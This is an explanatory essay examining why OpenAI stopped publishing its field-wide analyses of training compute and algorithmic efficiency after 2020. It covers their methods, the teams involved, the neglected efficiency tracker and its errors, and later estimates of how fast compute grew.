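# Why OpenAI stopped publishing its own analyses of AI trends after 2020

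## The two analyses and the teams behind them

OpenAI researchers published two analyses of trends across the AI field, one in 2018 and one in 2020, before the series stopped. *AI and compute* (2018) tracked how much computation the largest training runs used. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), better known by the title of its blog post, "AI and Efficiency", tracked how much less computation was needed to reach the same result as methods improved.

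Nobody has found an official explanation from OpenAI for why it stopped publishing these analyses. Several causes seem to have contributed at different times, so the reasons it stopped may differ from the reasons it didn't resume.

Both studies count the arithmetic operations used to train neural networks. Training means repeatedly showing a network examples and adjusting its internal numbers, and nearly all of that work is addition and multiplication. One such operation is a FLOP (floating-point operation), and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to train it. These totals are so large that OpenAI gave them in petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations a second for one day, or about 10^20 operations (10^15 × 86,400 seconds). Like a kilowatt-hour, it is a rate multiplied by a time.

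The doubling time of a quantity that grows exponentially is how long it takes to double. If the quantity grows by a factor G over a period T, its doubling time is T / log2(G). Algorithmic efficiency means how little training compute a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance, so a method that needs half the compute is twice as efficient. Scaling laws are formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data and training compute. Researchers use them to extrapolate from one family of models, whereas a trend analysis covers past models from all developers.

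### AI and Compute

Dario Amodei, then one of OpenAI's research leaders, and Danny Hernandez published the compute study on 16 May 2018. Hernandez said it was the first thing he worked on at OpenAI in *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), a podcast interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The study focused on compute because, of the three things that drive AI forward (better algorithms, more data and more compute), it is by far the easiest to count. Amodei and Hernandez counted the compute used to train a single model, rather than the speed of individual chips or the size of data centres, because they thought this number was most likely to track how powerful the best models were.

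OpenAI's chart shows fifteen systems. To be included, a system had to be relatively well known, have used a lot of compute for its time, and have enough published detail for an estimate. The chart runs from AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the boom in neural networks, to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, game-playing systems that the London laboratory DeepMind trained in 2017. This rule selects systems that used record amounts of compute and leaves out plenty of important work, some of which appears in an appendix. The 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, used only 0.089 petaflop/s-days, less than some image classifiers had used two or three years earlier.

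Amodei and Hernandez worked the totals out from the papers themselves. Where a paper described the network fully enough, they counted operations directly:

training compute = (add-multiplies per forward pass) × 2 × 3 × (training examples) × (passes through the data)

A forward pass is one run of the network on one example. The factor of 2 counts the addition and the multiplication in each add-multiply. The factor of 3 covers the forward pass and the backward pass, which works out how to correct the network and takes about twice as many operations. For AlexNet, 0.75 billion add-multiplies, 1.2 million images and 90 passes through the images give a little under 5 × 10^17 operations, which OpenAI reported as 0.0054 petaflop/s-days.

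Where a paper gave too little detail for a direct count, Amodei and Hernandez estimated compute from the hardware and training time. AlexNet trained for between five and six days on two graphics cards (GPUs), each with a peak speed of about 0.00158 petaflop/s. Real training never reaches the peak, so they assumed that GPUs ran at 33% of it, a figure from OpenAI's own experience. Multiplying these figures gave 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, which is very close to the direct count. The two methods agreed less closely for Neural Architecture Search, a large system, giving 22 and 31 petaflop/s-days.

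Some entries needed more guesswork. The production version of Google's translation system used 100 to 1,000 times more data than the version in the paper, but went through it once instead of ten times. That meant 10 to 100 times more training, so the team multiplied the figure for the paper's version by the geometric mean, about 32. In most cases they also checked with the people who had built the system. They aimed to be right within a factor of two or three.

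The headline result was a 300,000-fold rise, with a doubling time of 3.4 months. That rise is about 18.2 doublings, which at 3.4 months each take about 62 months, roughly the time between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. Errors in the individual estimates have little effect on the doubling time. If the AlexNet figure was three times too low and the AlphaGo Zero figure three times too high, the true rise would be about 33,000-fold, and the doubling time would still be only about four months.

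Sources from 2018 give slightly different numbers for the same underlying finding. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) preserves the wording from the day after publication, which compared a 3.5-month doubling time with an 18-month doubling for Moore's law, the long-run trend in computer hardware. Moore's law at that rate would have yielded a 12-fold rise. The chart's caption gave 3.43 months. OpenAI later changed the doubling time in the text to 3.4 months and the Moore's law figure to two years, which yields only a sevenfold rise.

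Better chips explain part of the growth, but OpenAI attributed most of it to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. From 2012 to 2014, most results used one to eight GPUs. From 2014 to 2016, the large ones used 10 to 100, and after that new techniques let researchers spread the work across many more chips. Amodei and Hernandez estimated that the biggest runs of 2018 used hardware that cost a few million dollars to buy. The world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware, so they saw room for several more years of growth. They wrote only that it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would not continue in the short term, which is a weaker claim than a forecast. Growth did slow. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* put it at about 4.2-fold a year after 2018, compared with roughly tenfold in OpenAI's trend.

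OpenAI returned to the subject once, in an addendum that extended the chart back to 1959. Hao (2019) covered the addendum for MIT Technology Review on 11 November 2019, in *The computing power needed to train AI is now rising seven times*. Girish Sastry, Jack Clark, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote the addendum. Clark ran OpenAI's policy work, and Brockman and Sutskever were co-founders. They used the same counting methods on systems such as the perceptron, an early learning machine, and LeNet-5, a reader of handwritten digits from the 1990s. Old papers often left out how the computing was done, so they aimed only for the right order of magnitude for these systems.

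They found two eras. From 1959 to 2012, training compute doubled about every two years, in step with Moore's law, and from 2012 it doubled every 3.4 months. The newer rate is about seven times as fast, which is where Hao's headline came from. AI's booms and "winters" barely showed in the data. OpenAI thought the change of pace probably had to do with limits on the compute earlier researchers could use and with how willing people were to spend on bigger experiments, though it said strong conclusions were difficult to draw.

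### AI and Efficiency

Once compute had been measured, the remaining uncertainty was in the other two factors, and Hernandez told Koehler and colleagues that he chose what to work on next on that basis. Algorithms are hard to measure because a typical paper reports a new record, such as a 1% gain in accuracy, but not the computing power used to reach it. Readers can't tell how much of the gain came from a better method and how much from more computing power. The units also differ between tasks, with ratings for Go players and separate scores for translations. Even on a single scale, equal gains can mean different things, since going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is far more impressive than going from 89% to 94%.

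Hernandez and Brown borrowed their approach from computer science, where people judge a sorting method by the number of steps it needs to finish a given job. They measured how much computation was needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. By their measurement, AlexNet's top-5 accuracy was 79.1%, the share of photographs for which its five best guesses included the right label. Hernandez led the research, and Tom Brown, an OpenAI colleague and friend, worked with him on the early experiments and the debugging.

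For most of the networks, they took open-source re-implementations, mainly the example models in the PyTorch software library, and trained them again on the same images with very little tuning. They counted operations only until a network first did as well as AlexNet. The training compute was operations per image × images per pass × passes needed. AlexNet needed 90 passes at 0.77 billion operations per image. EfficientNet-b0, a Google network from 2019, needed 4 passes at 0.39 billion. EfficientNet therefore used about 22 times fewer passes, with about half as many operations in each, so it needed about 44 times less compute. The table gives the same breakdown for each successive record holder.

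| Network | Date | Saving in passes | Saving per pass | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

Unusually, GoogLeNet used more compute per pass than AlexNet, but it learned so much faster that it needed far less compute overall. Unlike the other entries, the EfficientNet entry relies on training details that its authors provided by correspondence.

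A 44-fold saving in seven years means that efficiency doubled about every 16 months. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period. Most researchers who saw the result found it surprisingly high, and Hernandez said they tended to expect about tenfold. Efficiency in matching ResNet-50, a stronger image classifier from 2015, rose at almost the same rate, doubling every 17 months. Efficiency rose faster on other tasks. The Transformer matched a 2014 translation system three years later with 61 times less compute. AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero at Go after about a year with eight times less, but Hernandez and Brown warned that the game results came mostly from single research groups over short periods and belonged to a different regime.

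The two studies use the same unit, so their results can be multiplied. If the largest runs used 300,000 times more compute by 2018, and each operation achieved 25 times as much, "effective" compute had grown about 7.5 million-fold. Hernandez and Brown called this estimate more speculative than the rest of the paper. The 25-fold gain is the figure for ShuffleNet v2, because EfficientNet, the source of the paper's headline figure of 44, had not yet appeared. That is also why 80,000 Hours gave the efficiency gain as 25 times.

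The blog post estimates that training AlexNet took 3.1 teraflop/s-days (a teraflop/s-day is a thousandth of a petaflop/s-day), while the 2018 study put it at 5.4. The blog post probably counted each add-multiply as one operation instead of two. This doesn't change the ratios between networks, so it doesn't affect the headline result of either analysis.

Hernandez and Brown acknowledged that they had only a handful of data points on a few tasks, all with heavy investment and obvious progress, and that they did not know whether the rate held elsewhere. They counted only the final training run, not the failed attempts and searches before it. They declined to say whether the trend would continue. They also thought their method underestimated progress because it did not capture the moment when something first became possible. AlexNet was a huge advance on what came before, but the study doesn't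 measure that advance because AlexNet is its baseline, set at 1. They suggested that scaling laws might one day fill this gap by estimating how much compute an old method would have needed at a scale too expensive to run.

Two smaller admissions in the paper better show how sensitive the 44-fold figure is. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after only 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, so if its makers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Smoothing the schedule that sets how fast a network learns, a minor technical choice, often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. It is safe to conclude that reaching the same accuracy took tens of times less compute after seven years, but the data don't support a figure as precise as 44.

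### Foresight and Policy

Koehler and colleagues attributed both studies to the Foresight team, one of OpenAI's safety teams. Jack Clark, who led the Policy team, cited the compute figure in testimony to Congress in 2019, but he was an author only of the 2019 addendum. Both studies acknowledge him among the people who helped or commented. Hernandez belonged to the Foresight team and worked on both studies. The Foresight label fits Amodei less well, because he had much wider duties at the company.

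Foresight studied the field of machine learning, while the other safety teams that Hernandez described worked on training AI systems with human feedback, understanding what individual neurons do, and letting systems explore without causing damage. Hernandez called Foresight's members "mostly ex-physicists" who wanted to understand machine learning rather than set records, as most of the field did. In May 2020 the team had three physicists, two theoretical and one experimental, and was looking for engineers.

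Besides its trend analyses, the team had published "How AI Training Scales", which describes a measurement that predicts how many computers can usefully share a training task, and "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", which found that language models improved very smoothly as they grew. Both papers are as much about how to train models as about where the field is going. Hernandez did not see a clean split between safety and capability in this work, and thought better prediction helped with both.

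Before joining OpenAI, he was a data scientist at the video-streaming company Twitch. He then advised the grant-maker Open Philanthropy on forecasting, and there he began to think about forecasting AI. OpenAI never advertised a job measuring AI progress. He started talking to someone there, they talked more often, and that person became his manager.

The Policy team supplied the audience for the analyses. Clark was asking governments to measure AI before OpenAI had any study to show them. A month before the compute study came out, Clark (2018) told a House subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* that the United States should pick an agency to be its main measurer of AI, perhaps the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). He also suggested reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress until 1995. Hernandez told Koehler and colleagues that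 Foresight tried to produce good examples of measurement, hoping governments would start tracking such things themselves, and that it answered the Policy team's technical questions. Any explanation of why the series ended therefore has to cover both the people who could do the measuring and the people who had a use for it.

In June 2018, weeks after the analysis came out, Brockman cited its 300,000-fold figure at a House hearing (*Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*) and made measurement the first of his two policy recommendations. The second was international coordination. He thought measurement was the practical place to start on that too, since each government's measurers would have reason to talk to their counterparts abroad. A year later, Clark (2019) used the same figure in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* to argue that AI might advance faster than people intuitively expect, and that its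 technical weaknesses could grow along with the compute. He asked for the equivalent of "a publicly funded weather forecasting service" for AI.

The most concrete request concerned universities. If the leading experiments cost ten times more each year, academics soon cannot run them, and so cannot check what companies report. The addendum therefore suggested that governments increase funding for academic research. In the efficiency post, OpenAI asked more specifically for public money for compute, so that academics could replicate, reproduce and extend industry's work. Hernandez compared compute to particle accelerators, which he did not want to see entirely in private hands. In comments to NIST in June 2019, OpenAI (2019) had also proposed a government testbed for AI safety, with its own computing cluster for assessing systems. The same comments proposed standards for judging forecasters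 by their track records, which was Hernandez's old subject.

OpenAI argued that the efficiency study was also useful for policy, because officials who followed efficiency would better understand what AI systems cost to deploy and how quickly that cost was falling. It also pointed out that record efficiency often comes from academic groups with small budgets, whose work would not appear on a chart of the biggest spenders. VentureBeat (2020) noted that scientists at the Allen Institute for AI and two universities had already called in 2019 for papers to report efficiency alongside accuracy.

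The 2020 post gives no sign that it would be the last in a series. In it, OpenAI said it would start tracking efficiency records publicly, but it did not keep this up. It also invited anyone interested in this type of work to apply to its "Foresight or Policy team".

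## When the publishing stopped and what continued

OpenAI never announced an end to the series. It published its last study on 5 May 2020, and the last sign of work on the subject was an edit someone at the company made to the efficiency tracker 27 days later.

### The efficiency tracker

OpenAI planned to use the tracker to keep the efficiency study up to date. It said it would begin with records in image recognition and translation, consider adding more benchmarks over time, and credit outside researchers who sent in results it had missed. VentureBeat put the tracker, rather than the study, in its headline. Continued measurement would also be needed to notice a slowdown. Hernandez and Brown wrote that if efficiency gains shrank to something like a doubling every five years, most people would understand that algorithmic progress had slowed.

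OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020) is a small repository, a public folder of files on the code-sharing site GitHub ("SOTA" stands for state of the art). OpenAI created it on 13 April 2020 and last changed it on 1 June. It contains a page of text with four tables, a data file with the same entries, and a folder for calculations. It has twelve entries: six for AlexNet-level accuracy, two for ResNet-50-level accuracy, and two each for matching a translation system from 2014 and another from 2016. All twelve come from comparisons already in the paper. The newest, EfficientNet, dates from May 2019, almost a year before OpenAI created the repository.

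Anyone could propose an entry by submitting a change to the files. OpenAI asked submitters to update the data file and the tables, and to add their supporting calculations to the folder. Image classifiers could train only on ImageNet, while translation systems could use any data for the time being. Ideas for new benchmarks went to Hernandez's own work address. In June 2025 the calculations folder still held only a placeholder file named "analysis_goes_here", and the twelve entries had not changed.

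It isn't clear whether anyone tried to submit an entry. By January 2025 GitHub users had made 27 copies of the repository, which is usually the first step in proposing a change, but there were no open issues. OpenAI had called the calculation straightforward, since every training run produces the learning curve it needs, but Hernandez and Brown had needed unpublished details from the makers of EfficientNet and the Transformer. Most new entries would therefore have had to come from the people who built the record-setting systems, and they probably had little to gain from proving that they could match a 2012 result with less compute.

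The tracker also contains mistakes that nobody has corrected. It lists 17 teraflop/s-days for ResNet-50 and 0.75 for EfficientNet-b1, the slightly larger version of EfficientNet that matched it, and calls this a tenfold reduction. But 17 divided by 0.75 is about 23. The paper also gives the saving as tenfold, so the 0.75 is the likelier error, and there is enough published information to check it. Hernandez and Brown report that EfficientNet-b1 needed 71 passes through ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, and *EfficientNet* (2019), the paper that introduced the network, gives 0.70 billion operations per image:

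71 × (0.70 × 10^9) × (1.28 × 10^6) ≈ 6.4 × 10^16 operations ≈ 0.74 teraflop/s-days

This almost reproduces the tracker's figure. But the same calculation gives 1.03 for AlexNet, where the tracker has 3.1, and 0.023 for EfficientNet-b0, where it has 0.069. Those two entries are three times larger because they include the backward pass. The EfficientNet-b1 entry apparently omits this factor of three. Including it gives about 2.2 teraflop/s-days and a nearly eightfold saving, much closer to the published tenfold than to 23-fold.

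Five entries also give January dates for papers that came out in other months. The entry for ResNet-50 is dated 10 January 2015, but its paper appeared that December. A tenfold saving between December 2015 and May 2019 means that efficiency doubled every 12 or 13 months (about 14 if the saving was eightfold), not every 17 months as published. The January date fits the published figure better, so the paper may contain the same mistake. Hernandez and Brown were surprised at how closely the 17 months matched the 16 months for AlexNet, but some of that match may be accidental. The error doesn't affect the 44-fold headline result.

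### From the first study to the end of 2020

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 May 2018 | OpenAI publishes "AI and Compute" |
| November 2019 | OpenAI extends the compute data back to 1959 |
| 13 April 2020 | OpenAI creates the tracker's repository |
| 5 May 2020 | OpenAI publishes "AI and Efficiency" and announces the tracker |
| 22 May 2020 | 80,000 Hours releases its interview with Hernandez and says the Foresight team is hiring |
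| May 2020 | OpenAI introduces GPT-3, its largest language model to date |
| 1 June 2020 | OpenAI changes the tracker for the last time |
| Mid-2020 | OpenAI launches its first commercial product, paid access to its models |
| December 2020 | Dario Amodei tells colleagues he is leaving |
| 29 December 2020 | OpenAI announces his departure and says it will keep publishing research on AI's impact |

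Nothing from May 2020 suggests that the Foresight team was winding down. It was still hiring, and Hernandez told Koehler and colleagues that he was working on measuring AI progress. Updates to the tracker stopped in the same weeks that OpenAI introduced GPT-3 and prepared to sell access to its models. That work may have left people without time for the tracker, but the dates alone can't establish this.

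It is harder to say when OpenAI gave up on a third study, or whether anyone decided to. The two main analyses came out two years apart, so a third wouldn't have looked late until about May 2022. The end of the tracker in June 2020 and the lack of a third study in the following years are separate things to explain. An event in December 2020 came too late to have stopped the tracker but could easily have prevented a third study.

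OpenAI came closest to saying what would happen to this kind of work in its statement of 29 December, which announced that Amodei and a handful of colleagues were leaving to start a new project (OpenAI, 2020). Mira Murati, who had just taken on responsibility for research, product and partnerships, said the company would "continue to conduct and publish research on the impact and challenges of AI", independently of its immediate product goals. She didn't mention measuring trends. Her wording could cover almost any study of AI and society, and OpenAI later published many such studies.

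### What OpenAI went on publishing

Scaling research continued for a while. "Scaling Laws for Transfer" came out in 2021 with Hernandez as its lead author. In a 2023 Clearer Thinking podcast interview, *How quickly is AI advancing?*, he described its finding that as models grow, they get predictably better at applying what they learned from one kind of data to another. The paper reports experiments on a single family of models and doesn't measure how anything changed from year to year, though it is about the whole field in the sense that other developers can use its result.

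OpenAI also began to study how AI relates to work. "GPTs are GPTs" (2023) estimated how many of the tasks in American jobs language models could affect. GDPval (2025) tests models on tasks taken from real occupations and has experts compare the results with human work. It is the closest of these publications to a study of the field because it includes models from several developers. But it scores the models' output and gives no figures for the compute or data used to train them.

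System cards, the reports that OpenAI issues alongside new models, are narrower. Each covers one model or a few related ones and mostly describes their risks and test results. They are of little use for tracking inputs. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of the research centre's scoring of AI developers, gave OpenAI a zero for explaining how it acquires training data. The system card for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models lists only broad categories of data, such as public internet data and material from partners.

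The largest body of later measurement is about ChatGPT. "How People Use ChatGPT" (2025) examined what people ask the chatbot to do, and in February 2026 OpenAI turned this into OpenAI Signals, a public data series updated quarterly (OpenAI, 2026). Signals tracks how usage varies by country and age group and how much of it is for work. It also uses automated systems to sort messages into "asking", "doing" and "expressing". OpenAI publishes only totals for large groups, with random noise added to protect users' privacy. The first release covered only consumer accounts, so it probably understated use at work. OpenAI's *Research and analysis* page now links to a separate series on businesses.

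Signals is far more developed as a public measurement than the 2020 tracker ever was. In its third version, *OpenAI Signals v3.0*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) released data that anyone may reuse with credit and explained the method. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* used the data to compare changes in the age of users across 111 countries. OpenAI justifies the series by describing credible measurement as part of public infrastructure, in terms close to those Clark used in Congress in 2018. So the company still sees value in publishing regular measurements for policymakers, but it now measures its own product, for which it has data that nobody else can collect. To chart the whole field, it would need figures from its competitors.

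Parameter Golf, a contest OpenAI ran in the spring of 2026, came closest to the company's earlier interest in efficiency. According to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, entrants had to train a language model in ten minutes on eight high-end chips, and the model and its training code together had to fit in 16 megabytes. The entrant whose model best predicted a fixed set of web text would win. The contest reversed the 2020 method by fixing the compute and scoring the result.

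More than 1,000 people submitted over 2,000 entries to the contest. OpenAI reproduced every record on the main leaderboard itself, and on days when hundreds of entries arrived, it used an AI tool to sort them for human review. Runpod, a cloud company, sponsored $1 million of computing, and OpenAI used the contest to look for talent. The 2020 tracker had no such help, which may largely explain why it stayed empty. But the contest's scores measure how well people did at one unusual task over a few weeks, so they can't be used to show a trend for the field.

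### What a search does and doesn't find

No OpenAI study since May 2020 appears to measure an input to AI across the whole field, over several years, with a published method. OpenAI executives have quoted growth rates since then, but without the list of systems and worked calculations that came with the 2018 chart. As of June 2026, OpenAI's latest addition to the 2018 study's web page was the 2019 addendum. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated in November 2026, provides the kind of figure OpenAI used to produce, putting growth in the training compute of leading language models at fivefold a year.

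No public successor has turned up, though the search may have missed one. OpenAI may well track these trends internally, and it would be surprising if a company that spends so much on compute didn't.

Neither OpenAI nor the people who did the work appear to have explained why the analyses stopped. Hernandez discussed both trends with Clearer Thinking in August 2023, but didn't say why OpenAI had stopped. By then he had also worked at Anthropic, which Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded. He said his efficiency estimate had probably been too low, since newer work suggested a doubling every nine to twelve months. He thought growth in spending on the largest models had slowed from perhaps eightfold a year to between twofold and fourfold, but added that much of the information was private and hard to estimate. That would have made such a study difficult in 2023, but he didn't give it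 as a reason for OpenAI stopping in 2020.

### Three tests for the proposed causes

No explanation is on record, so the proposed causes can only be judged by circumstantial evidence, of which timing is the easiest to check. MLCommons (2021), an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, opened its own repository for measuring algorithmic efficiency on 16 February 2021. That can't be why OpenAI's tracker became inactive more than eight months earlier, though it might have made reviving the tracker seem less worthwhile. Anything else that happened after June 2020 could likewise help explain only why the tracker wasn't revived.

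Any proposed cause must also be one that could have stopped this kind of study. Many changes at OpenAI would have made it harder to publish a new model's design but would not have affected a chart built from other people's papers. For instance, a rule against revealing OpenAI's own training runs would remove its systems from the compute chart but leave everyone else's on it. The chart would lack the data it needs only if the other labs also stopped publishing enough detail.

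Computing costs fail this test, at least for the original method. The efficiency paper lists fifteen networks that Hernandez and Brown trained themselves. Training each one once for the full 90 passes through the data would take about 0.3 petaflop/s-days in total, counting additions and multiplications separately. AlphaGo Zero used roughly 5,000 times as much. Even with extra runs for testing, OpenAI could easily have afforded to repeat the exercise every year. Doing the same for large language models would have cost far more.

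The last test is whether other AI companies behaved the same way. If OpenAI stopped because particular people left, other labs had no reason to stop, and those people might have continued the work elsewhere. If commercial pressure was the cause, labs under similar pressure should have stopped publishing at around the same time. This is the weakest test, because a company that never published trend analyses had nothing to stop. A lab that once published them, or that hired people who had, is a much better comparison.

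## Whether the measurements had run their course

The most mundane explanation is that OpenAI had already gained what it could from both studies. If training compute had stopped following the published trend, a third study would have had to report that, and if researchers had lost interest in ImageNet, few people would have cared about another doubling of efficiency on it. Both happened to some degree, but that doesn't show they were the reason the series ended.

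### How long anyone could pay for the trend

OpenAI wrote in 2018 that cost would eventually limit the growth in training compute, but it gave no date. Within two months, Ryan Carey, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, had calculated one in *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018). He needed three numbers: how fast the cost of the largest experiment was growing, how much the largest experiment so far had cost, and the most that anyone would spend on one.

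At the doubling time OpenAI first published, 3.5 months, compute grows tenfold in about a year. The price of a given amount of compute was falling much more slowly, tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so Carey concluded that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He started from AlphaGo Zero, which he roughly guessed had cost about $10 million. DeepMind had spent as much as $35 million on the hardware, but it also used that hardware for other projects. The final run would also have cost $35 million at Google's public prices, but those were perhaps ten times what Google itself paid.

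Carey took the research budgets of Amazon and Google, about $20 billion a year each, as the ceiling on what a company could spend on one experiment. Spending would take 3.5 to 4.5 years to rise from $10 million to $20 billion. The US government could sustain the trend for five or six years if it spent 1% of GDP, or $200 billion, on one experiment, about the same share as it once spent on the Manhattan Project. If new chips made compute a thousand times cheaper than expected, the trend would last another three or four years, so his outer limit was about a decade.

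Carey found that compute takes 0.97 years to grow tenfold, but mistakenly used 0.97 as the number of tenfold increases per year. With the correction, cost rises tenfold every 1.05 to 1.3 years and private money lasts 3.5 to 4.2 years, so nothing important changes.

Carey quotes what Brockman had told Congress a few weeks earlier: "We expect this to continue for the next 5 years". Carey called this a bold prediction because, by his figures, no company could have kept up with the trend for that long. He also thanked Hernandez for discussing the post with him. So Hernandez, one of the people who had measured the trend, knew by mid-2018 that it might have only a few years left.

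### Fast growth as bad news

OpenAI had presented the trend as a reason to prepare for much more capable systems. Ben Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, argued that the same data could just as easily imply slower progress. People already knew what AI systems could do in 2018, so if building those systems had taken far more compute than anyone realised, each unit of compute had contributed less than people assumed. Growth that fast was also harder to sustain than they had assumed. Garfinkel, who worked at the same institute as Carey, therefore expected progress to slow fairly soon and people to be underwhelmed by how far AI had got by then.

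Training compute grew 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, while Moore's law would have given a sevenfold increase. If AI needed another advance as large, repeating that growth from Carey's starting point of $10 million would cost $3 trillion at 2018 prices. Someone who thought that compute had only kept pace with Moore's law would have expected the second advance to be cheap.

Garfinkel considered this pessimistic reading the default, since people in other fields, his main example being drug development, worry when research spending rises much faster than results. He allowed one exception, which was that AI systems might become able to do much of what humans do once they had roughly the compute of a human brain. Faster growth would then bring that moment closer, perhaps to five years away instead of ten. He doubted that anyone could make every step of that argument convincing.

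*On AI and Compute*, an essay from March 2019, offers a partial reply. It treats an AI system's capability as its compute multiplied by the quality of its algorithms. If compute turns out to be higher than expected, the algorithms may be worse than people thought, as Garfinkel held. But people may also have underestimated the system's capability, which nobody can measure precisely.

Hernandez commented on a draft of Garfinkel's post, and in 2020 he conceded much of its argument. He told Koehler and colleagues that the compute result had moved him modestly towards expecting more progress, but that this wasn't obvious. He also said that progress would probably slow if the compute trend had been driving it and then ended. He thought the measurement belonged somewhere in people's arguments, though he wasn't sure where.

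The disagreement is about how much better AI had become, and neither OpenAI study measured that. The efficiency study arguably supports Garfinkel's case, because if effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold, even more had gone into producing the same results. Hernandez suggested measuring the results themselves, for example by estimating the economic value of neural networks, which he thought had grown exponentially from roughly zero in 2008. Another of his ideas was to ask people to compare pairs of research results and pick the more impressive, as Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen had done for physics and other sciences. He guessed that this would show AI advancing at a constant rate. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a study of either kind. Its researchers still had questions about trends in 2020, but these were much harder to answer than how much compute a system had used.

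### What the trend predicted for GPT-3

DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 and OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in May 2020, 31 months later. At OpenAI's published rate, the largest training run should have grown in that time by

2^(31 / 3.4) ≈ 2^9.1 ≈ 550 times

Carey gives AlphaGo Zero's training compute as 1,860 petaflop/s-days, so a run on the trend line in May 2020 would have used about a million petaflop/s-days. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports 3,640 petaflop/s-days (3.14 × 10^23 FLOP) for GPT-3. That is roughly 1/280 of the trend value and about twice what AlphaGo Zero used 31 months earlier, a slower rate of doubling than Moore's law.

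Errors in the estimates can't explain a gap this large. Even if the AlphaGo Zero figure were three times too high, GPT-3 would still fall short of the trend by a factor of about 95.

The most likely reason the trend ended is money. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate of $4.6 million for training GPT-3. A run 280 times larger would have cost about $1.3 billion at the same price. At Carey's growth rates, a cost of $10 million would have grown to between $0.7 billion and $1.9 billion in 31 months. OpenAI had $500 million in cloud credits from Microsoft to cover all its work. The paper's cost estimates for famous systems fall over time, from $35 million for AlphaGo Zero in 2017 to $12 million for AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft, in 2019, and then to $4.6 million for GPT-3. These figures are rough, but they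 suggest that the trend ended long before anyone came near Carey's $20 billion ceiling. Carey had called his dates upper bounds and said that growth might stop sooner.

Growth in training compute then picked up again, but not to the old rate. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP for PaLM, a Google language model, roughly eight times the figure for GPT-3. The old trend would have multiplied compute by about 110 in the 23 months between the releases of GPT-3 and PaLM. By PaLM's release, the largest published runs used about 1/4,000 of the compute that the old trend would have reached.

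OpenAI had an earlier chance to notice the slowdown. When it extended the chart backwards in a November 2019 addendum, it added nothing from after 2017, although the trend implied that the largest run should have grown about 160-fold by then. Eight months earlier, *On AI and Compute* had pointed out that there was no good data on whether recent projects still fitted the trend. OpenAI wrote in the addendum that it was very uncertain about the future, but that it was difficult to be confident the rapid growth would stop. OpenAI may only have been interested in the history, but the omission is the best evidence that it passed up an update that might have been awkward.

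The GPT-3 paper is evidence against the idea that OpenAI stopped publishing its analyses out of embarrassment. It includes a table of training compute for all eight sizes of the model, in the same unit as the 2018 chart, and shows the calculation behind each figure. Anyone with the chart could work out how far growth in compute had fallen short of the earlier trend, and a company that wanted to hide this is unlikely to have published the table.

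### The later estimate

Sevilla and colleagues, most of them at universities, collected 123 notable systems from 1952 to 2022. Where a paper didn't state its training compute, they estimated it with OpenAI's methods from 2018. They found that training compute doubled every 5.7 months from 2012 to 2022, compared with OpenAI's estimate of 3.4 months. A doubling time of d months means that compute grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) each year, which is about 11.5 for OpenAI's trend and about 4.3 for the later estimate. Over five years, the faster rate multiplies compute about 200,000-fold and the slower one about 1,500-fold.

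| Systems counted | Period | Doubling time (months) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 15 | 2012 to 2017 | 3.4 | 11.5 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues, all 31 | 2012 to 2017 | 3.7 | 9.5 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 24 without the largest | 2012 to 2017 | 4.5 | 6.3 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues, all 93 | 2012 to 2022 | 5.7 | 4.3 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues, largest only | 2015 to 2022 | 9.9 | 2.3 times |

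Most of the difference comes from the period covered. For OpenAI's own years, a sample twice the size gives a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's figure. Extending the period to 2022 raises it to 5.7 months, which accounts for about four-fifths of the gap if growth is counted in doublings per year. The choice of systems matters more if the very largest are excluded. Without seven unusually large systems, the doubling time for OpenAI's period rises to 4.5 months, so more than half the gap appears before the period is extended.

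OpenAI's figure was about right for the years it covered, but there were too few systems from those years to estimate it precisely. Sevilla and colleagues' 95% range for the same period is 2.8 to 6.2 months, which includes their own later estimate.

They also found that compute doubled every 4.5 months after December 2017, so it grew faster within each half of the decade than over the decade as a whole. This is possible because the fitted line for the second half starts about 20 times lower than the first line ends, presumably since the later sample contains many more ordinary-sized systems.

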